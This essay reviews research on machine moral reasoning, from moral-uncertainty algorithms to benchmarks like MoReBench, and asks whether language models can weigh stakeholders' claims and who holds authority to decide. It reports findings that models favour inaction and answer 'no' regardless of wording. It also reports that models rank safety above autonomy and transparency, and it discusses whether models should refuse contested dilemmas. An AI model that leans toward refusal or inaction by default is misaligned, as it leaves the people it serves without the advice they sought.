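Kolker and colleagues tested the proposal on a dilemma from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. New supplies arrive in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying and Carla a 10 per cent chance.

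| Theories and their ranking | Plan chosen | Weighted objections |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, then Carla's welfare | Steal and leave money | 0.147 |

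The outcome depends heavily on the ranking. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal has to wait, even though his chance of surviving 200 minutes at those odds is about one in 90 million. The fixed order of aims in the British kidney rules has the same drawback.

Kolker and colleagues say that stealing matches intuition when the two people's welfare ranks equally, because Hal is in greater danger. But on their figures the choice is close. Stealing raises Hal's expected score by 1.28 and lowers Carla's by 1.10, so someone who added the scores would reverse the decision by counting Carla's welfare a fifth more than Hal's. The program needs no such weight because it counts objections regardless of size. However, it counts each theory's objections separately, so if its designers listed one theory as two nearly identical versions, the number of objections counted from that theory would double. The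 rule of following the likelier theory had the same problem.

The program took less than a tenth of a second per run, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation required to grow exponentially and recommend the program for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. They contrast it with an earlier system by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, which is closer to a moral parliament. In that system, each theory has a limited supply of votes to use over a series of decisions, and its influence depends on its probability.

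### Five outlooks and a sleeping baby

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, to estimate how likely each possible action was to be the best under each of five moral outlooks. The outlooks were based on consequences, duties, virtue, care and social justice. The researchers used a formula to merge the five sets of estimates into a reward, which they used to retrain a program that had already learned its main task. They penalized the program for straying too far from what it had learned.

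In one test, a simulated robot crossed an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk. The grid held five crying babies and six sleeping ones, and entering a baby's square soothed it if it was crying or woke it if it was asleep. After retraining, the robot soothed crying babies and avoided sleeping ones almost perfectly but did not always find an ideal route. A reward set by hand, with a point for each crying baby and a point off for each sleeping one, worked better. The language model sometimes wrote that a baby was asleep to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then went right anyway, although going up would also have brought the robot closer to the milk.

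The merged scores helped more in a driving game, where a car had to avoid collisions but could rescue grandmothers stuck in traffic. With a hand-set reward of 400 points per rescue, the car saved many grandmothers but kept changing lanes and crashing. With the merged scores, it saved fewer but did its main task much better. It crashed more often than a car trained only to avoid collisions, but saved more grandmothers than a car trained on simulated human feedback, which came from a program following fixed rules.

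Dubey and colleagues also tried replacing their formula with majority voting, the highest score or a plain average. The formula did best on most of the side goals, but they had chosen those goals themselves and had not yet asked people to judge the program's choices. They recommend it for routine, low-stakes work such as helping in a kitchen.

Engineers designed the formula to combine sensor readings, and it gives less weight to a reading that conflicts with the rest. This makes sense for thermometers, because one that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but less sense for moral outlooks, especially when a single language model has produced all five. Suppose four outlooks mildly favoured the large hospital and only the duty-based one treated the evictions as a grave wrong. An expected choiceworthiness calculation would include the gravity of that wrong, but the formula would discount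 the duty-based judgement because it conflicted with the others.

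## Language models given dilemmas with many stakeholders

Dubey and colleagues asked a language model for numbers and used a formula to make the choice, whereas Yaacov would have the model itself deliberate. (A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions.) He argues that people can't keep track of everything involved in a decision such as where to put an airport. A planner can follow some of the links between noise, jobs, roads and land, but minds are limited and organisations divide up the work, so many indirect effects go unexamined. An authority that compensates thousands of households at once also tends to pay by formula, with little regard for what each household is losing. Yaacov thinks a machine could, in principle, take in far more of this information and treat it more consistently.

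He also objects that systems like Dubey's evaluate only the means. If every possible launch site for a weather balloon would destroy a village's only source of clean water, nobody should launch the balloon. A system built to launch balloons will still search for the best site.

### From a moral map to a decision

Yaacov would first train his system on moral philosophy, then on cases where a respectable principle leads to an indefensible conclusion. Utilitarianism, for instance, might favour killing one healthy person to give his organs to five patients. The system should learn from these cases a threshold that excludes morally unacceptable arguments. Each community can set its own weights above that threshold. A country with little crime may put privacy ahead of security, and one with a lot of crime may do the opposite, but neither may discriminate against a religious minority.

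Faced with a particular decision, the system would then work as follows:

1. It draws a "moral map" of the stakeholders and the conflict between their claims.
2. It discards any argument that fails the threshold.
3. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict. Integration meets every claim, compromise meets each claim in part, and compensation sets one claim aside but fully makes up for the loss. Yaacov takes these three from the philosopher Daniel Statman.
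4. While it looks, it asks questions about the facts and the arguments, and adds the answers to the map.
5. If no resolution works, it expands the map as far as it can, weighs the reasons and picks the option with the strongest support. The people who lose may still be owed an apology or compensation.

In Dana's case, paying for her neighbour's taxi would be integration. Helping her friend until it was time to leave for the hospital would be a compromise, and driving the neighbour but spending the next weekend unpacking her friend's boxes might be compensation.

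The search for new options is the best part of the design. The Roskill Commission never scored Foulness with Luton held at its current size, and Dana left the taxi out of the first sum. A system that keeps looking for other options might find ones like these before it weighs anything.

The threshold is harder to defend. Yaacov thinks it should exclude refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million. Most people would agree, but someone who holds that killing the innocent is always wrong would not, so whoever trains the threshold settles that dispute before the deliberation begins. A bigger gap is that the design has no method for forecasting ripple effects, which were the main reason for wanting a machine. The system can generate questions such as how many families would lose sleep if Luton grew, but somebody still has to work out the answers.

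Yaacov calls the process a "conceptual sketch" and reports no tests of it. He assumes that something has already alerted the system to a moral problem, and he leaves open how the system should determine when its map is complete.

Lisa Dargasz built and tested a simpler system in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her simulated robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge, and people sometimes fall into the river below. It learns that a drowning person is a reason to attempt a rescue, that a person on the bridge is a reason not to barge past, and which reason comes first if it can't act on both. These reasons are much like Ross's duties with a ranking added. The robot learns them from a "moral judge" that gives it feedback, which in the tests was another program with fixed rules. The tests show that a machine can learn to act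 on reasons its designer already had in mind.

An adviser on an airport would have to list the stakeholders, predict the effects on them and weigh their claims. Doing all three well would not by itself give the adviser the authority to decide. The evidence is quite different for each task.

### Listing the stakeholders

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) graded how models reason about a dilemma instead of which option they pick. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might be whether a response lists the people affected. Each had a weight from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (critically important), and a language model checked which criteria each response met.

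The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on half the scenarios, mainly by grading the reasoning each model wrote before its final answer. On average, the models met 52.7 per cent of the criteria for identifying what matters, 47.9 per cent of those for connecting and trading off the considerations, and 81.1 per cent of those for avoiding harmful advice. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.

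These figures look worse than they are. Companies such as OpenAI usually show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can omit a stakeholder that the full reasoning mentions. When some of the experts wrote their best 500-word analyses of 30 scenarios, the two groups also fell well short of the maximum score of 1, averaging 0.53 and 0.55.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argued that the models had faced a harder task than the experts. The models had to select and organise points for an essay, while the experts only had to list what a good essay should cover. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write such lists for 100 of the scenarios. Lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the experts' points.

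Much weaker models scored nearly as well as the best ones. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, reached 81.2 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. But the small gap may mean that the test is too easy for us to learn much about either the weaker models or the best ones.

They also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, since they combined several demands into one. But more general criteria are also easier to meet, and language models rewrote the criteria used to score other language models.

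The points that only one side listed matter more for decisions with ripple effects. In the 100 scenarios where the experts listed the most points that the models lacked, they had 2,542 such points, while 11 models listed 5,748 that the experts lacked. Many of the models' extra points were advice on how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. Among these unshared points, the experts had more about institutional, social or public effects (198 against 135) and about careers, money or reputation (152 against 85). A language model sorted the points into categories, so the counts are rough, but they suggest that models were weakest on the wider consequences that Yaacov wants a machine for.

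Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that tests of this kind have a deeper problem, because they rely on prepackaged scenarios with the morally relevant features already highlighted. The average scenario in *MoReBench* is 195 words long, and nearly every detail is there for a reason. An official in 2020 who asked a model how to get people back into restaurants might not have mentioned schools. A model that finds every stakeholder in a test scenario could still miss the ones its user has forgotten.

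Models can also search public writing for stakeholders. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) found that a language-model workflow recovered many of the main themes that policy analysts had identified in public opinion, and did so faster. It also warned that the data may not represent the public. Saleha, the garment worker who hid from foreign buyers, had never heard of the Harkin bill, so she would not have appeared in any collection of comments on it.

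### Predicting the effects

There is much less evidence on whether models can predict how a decision will affect the stakeholders. *MoReBench* includes some simple causal links. In one scenario, a school considers AI tutors for its chess team. GPT-5-mini identified that relying on the tutors could weaken the students' own thinking and so make them lose matches, but Gemini 2.5 Pro missed this.

Predicting ripple effects requires longer chains of such links. If a model is right about each link 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get every link in a chain of five right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). People's errors compound in the same way, and the beer game shows how badly people can do with a short chain, so a model needn't be perfect to be useful.

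*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a model to rate how severe, widespread and plausible various harms would be, because asking people to rate so many would have taken too long and cost too much. To check the ratings, the researchers had 109 Americans rate 234 scenarios. This comparison can show whether the model shares the public's expectations, but finding out whether the model or the public is right would require waiting to see what happened.

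Past decisions are poor tests of a model's foresight. A model asked today to forecast the effects of Eat Out to Help Out was probably trained on text that describes them. Researchers would have to collect models' forecasts about new policies before the results came in, then compare them with forecasts by officials and outside experts.

Records can also mislead a model when earlier decisions shaped them, as doctors' choices shaped the records of the liver waiting list. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tests whether language models address this problem, which it calls decision dependency, in child welfare and healthcare. Both settings used synthetic records, and the study did not measure whether a model's warning changed practitioners' decisions.

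### Weighing the claims

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of faulty weighing. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group.

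The models favored inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when the town council asks whether to close the coal plant and when it asks whether to keep it open. Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for 474 new participants and when they used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

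No moral theory recommends either bias as such. A theory of duties may treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, but the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The "no" bias depends on the wording of the question, so it isn't a moral view.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Training a model to behave as its developer and users like can therefore unintentionally distort its moral advice.

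All four models in the first study are now old, and later ones may do better. But other researchers have found similar instability. Oh and Demberg (2025) showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) put unrelated text before a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar, who are more optimistic than most, report that such emotional distractions shifted judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. Xu, Zhu and Yan found in 50,400 trials that all nine models they tested favoured some people over others based on protected attributes.

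More stakeholders can make a model's weighing of their interests less stable. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied tasks where one answer has to satisfy several people who want different things. A model that judges how satisfied each person would be, and combines these judgements in the same step, uses weights that nobody chose and that shift from one answer to the next. In an invented example, an airport plan that satisfies passengers at 9 out of 10 and residents at 1 scores 5 if the two groups count equally, but 5.8 if the weights drift to 60 per cent for passengers and 40 per cent for residents. A rival plan that satisfies both groups at 5 scores 5 with either set of weights, so the drift alone turns a tie into a win for the first plan. Drift has the greatest effect when some people gain a lot and others lose a lot, which is also when a fair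 decision matters most.

Zheng and colleagues propose fixing the weights before the model sees any of the possible answers, then estimating each person's satisfaction separately. The Mexico City analysts did much the same with their officials. Yaacov would object that deliberation can change how we understand a problem, so weights fixed earlier may no longer fit. Both points are sound. A planner who learns halfway through that one village has no other source of water should change the weights openly and score every plan again.

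A system can also become more consistent without getting better at moral judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a model to argue about dilemmas from five moral outlooks, and in its title calls the resulting models "decisive but pliable". The researchers took the dilemmas from classical works and used a logic program to check that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. This made the dilemmas cleaner but removed every compromise. The scenarios in *MoReBench* likewise offer two actions. Such tests can't measure how well a model searches for a third option, and Yaacov's proposal largely depends on that search.

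Chiu and colleagues also tested how well models reason within a named theory. The average score was 65.9 for Kant's theory of duties and 64.8 for an early form of utilitarianism, but 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 for a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. When one model scores options under several outlooks, as in Dubey and colleagues' work, an outlook may therefore lose because the model produces weak arguments for it.

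In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that tests overemphasize verdicts and assume that each case has a correct one, although reasonable people can disagree. But if a model's verdict changes when only the label on an option changes, that is a fault on any view of morality, so researchers can test for consistency without first agreeing on the right answers.

Passing such tests might not show that a model is morally competent. A 2026 paper in *Nature*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes good moral performance from moral competence. A model could perform well by repeating arguments it had read about similar cases, which would give little assurance that it could handle a new one. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of its authors works, the paper explains why current tests don't prove competence and how better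 ones could.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave, and neither document tells a model to follow a single moral theory.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to spread its confidence across different ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. It puts more weight on acting well in practice than on theorising, and lists many values to consider, such as privacy, fairness and people's autonomy, without ranking them. It also sets a few absolute limits, including never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. These are side constraints in Nozick's sense, so they don't require Claude to prevent as many attacks as possible. Claude can always obey all of them by refusing to act, so they can't conflict the way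 promises to two friends can.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command that ranks the company's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that use its models, then the user's. Under the February 2025 version, a model should consider the benefit of humanity when interpreting its rules, but should not act directly to promote that benefit unless someone instructs it to. This comes close to forbidding a model to use utilitarianism as a decision procedure.

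Both documents, like Ross, leave most of the weighing to judgement in each case. They describe what the companies want, but training may produce something else. The companies whose models Cheung and colleagues tested presumably didn't want models that answer no both to a question and to its opposite.

### One weighting everywhere

Thousands of councils might ask the same model for advice. If it gives safety too much weight, they will all get the same mistaken advice. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

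Different models may not provide much variety either. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) asked several models to choose between pairs of values in settings such as banking, medicine and marketing. The models consistently put safety above human autonomy and transparency, and the setting made only a small difference. They included Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are no longer current.

A defender can say that treating like cases alike is a virtue. Few people would bring back the donor zones that the British liver score replaced. Human advisers also use the same weights as one another. For example, every department uses the same Treasury guidance to value a year of healthy life.

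Suppose 100 councils face the same question, and each has a 30 per cent chance of getting it wrong when deciding on its own. On average 30 will be wrong, but some will almost certainly be right, and the others can learn from them. If all 100 follow a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the average falls to ten. But there is then a 10 per cent chance that every council is wrong, and the mistake is harder to notice because no council has a neighbour that got it right.

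This comparison assumes that the question has a right answer. If pluralists are correct, two towns may reasonably choose differently between a quiet valley and more jobs, and a shared model can do harm without making a mistake. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) warns that reducing a moral disagreement to one recommendation can suppress minority views and make the result harder to challenge. It proposes showing several plausible recommendations, how often each occurs, and whose values they represent. Yaacov's local weights would also help, if communities really chose them. He leaves open whether the weights should come from experts, ordinary people or both, and a residents' association and an airline would probably disagree about that.

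### Authority to decide

Even if a model did all of this better than the Roskill Commission, the people of Cublington could still ask what gave it the right to move them. They could vote against a minister or take a public body to court for compensation, but they would have neither option with a language model.

People usually reply that the model only advises, so whoever acts on the advice remains responsible. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) considers what this means for research funding. If models support or replace the academics who review applications, responsibility for the decisions moves partly or wholly from the academics to the funding councils. The councils would then have to watch for biases and side effects, such as applicants writing to please the model.

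Responsibility therefore remains, but it can be harder to trace. A model adds to Thompson's problem of many hands, because the people who trained it and those who chose to use it also contribute to the decision. His test still roughly applies. An official who knew that models are biased toward answering "no" should have asked the question both ways, and a developer who knew this should have warned the official.

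A defender might add that a model leaves better evidence than a committee. An inquiry can't rerun the Cabinet meeting of July 2020 with one fact changed, but it could rerun a model if somebody had kept the same version. The model's written reasoning would be weaker evidence, because it may not show how the model reached its answer. Chiu and colleagues found no clear relationship, on their main measure, between the quality of models' reasoning and the quality of their final answers. They found a moderate relationship after adjusting for length, but they tested so few models that it could have been chance.

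Models could leave the hardest questions to people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that they rarely do, and that this may push people to decide quickly when they would otherwise have hesitated. It recommends letting a model decline to choose, and keeping a record for someone to review. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) asks whether a model should refuse whenever a conflict has no generally accepted answer. A model that did so would refuse most of the questions on which officials want advice. Refusing can also favour one side, since if nobody decides whether to build an airport, the valley stays quiet and the existing runways stay full.

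*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes a more modest role in government, in which models collect, compare and summarise material and draft documents, and people review the results. This leaves authority with officials only if they can check the work. Models are useful here largely because they can search more text than a team could read, so the team can't read all of it to see what a summary left out. Officials can check a sample, or ask the people they expect the decision to affect whether the summary includes their concerns. Neither check would reliably find a stakeholder whom both the officials and the model had missed.
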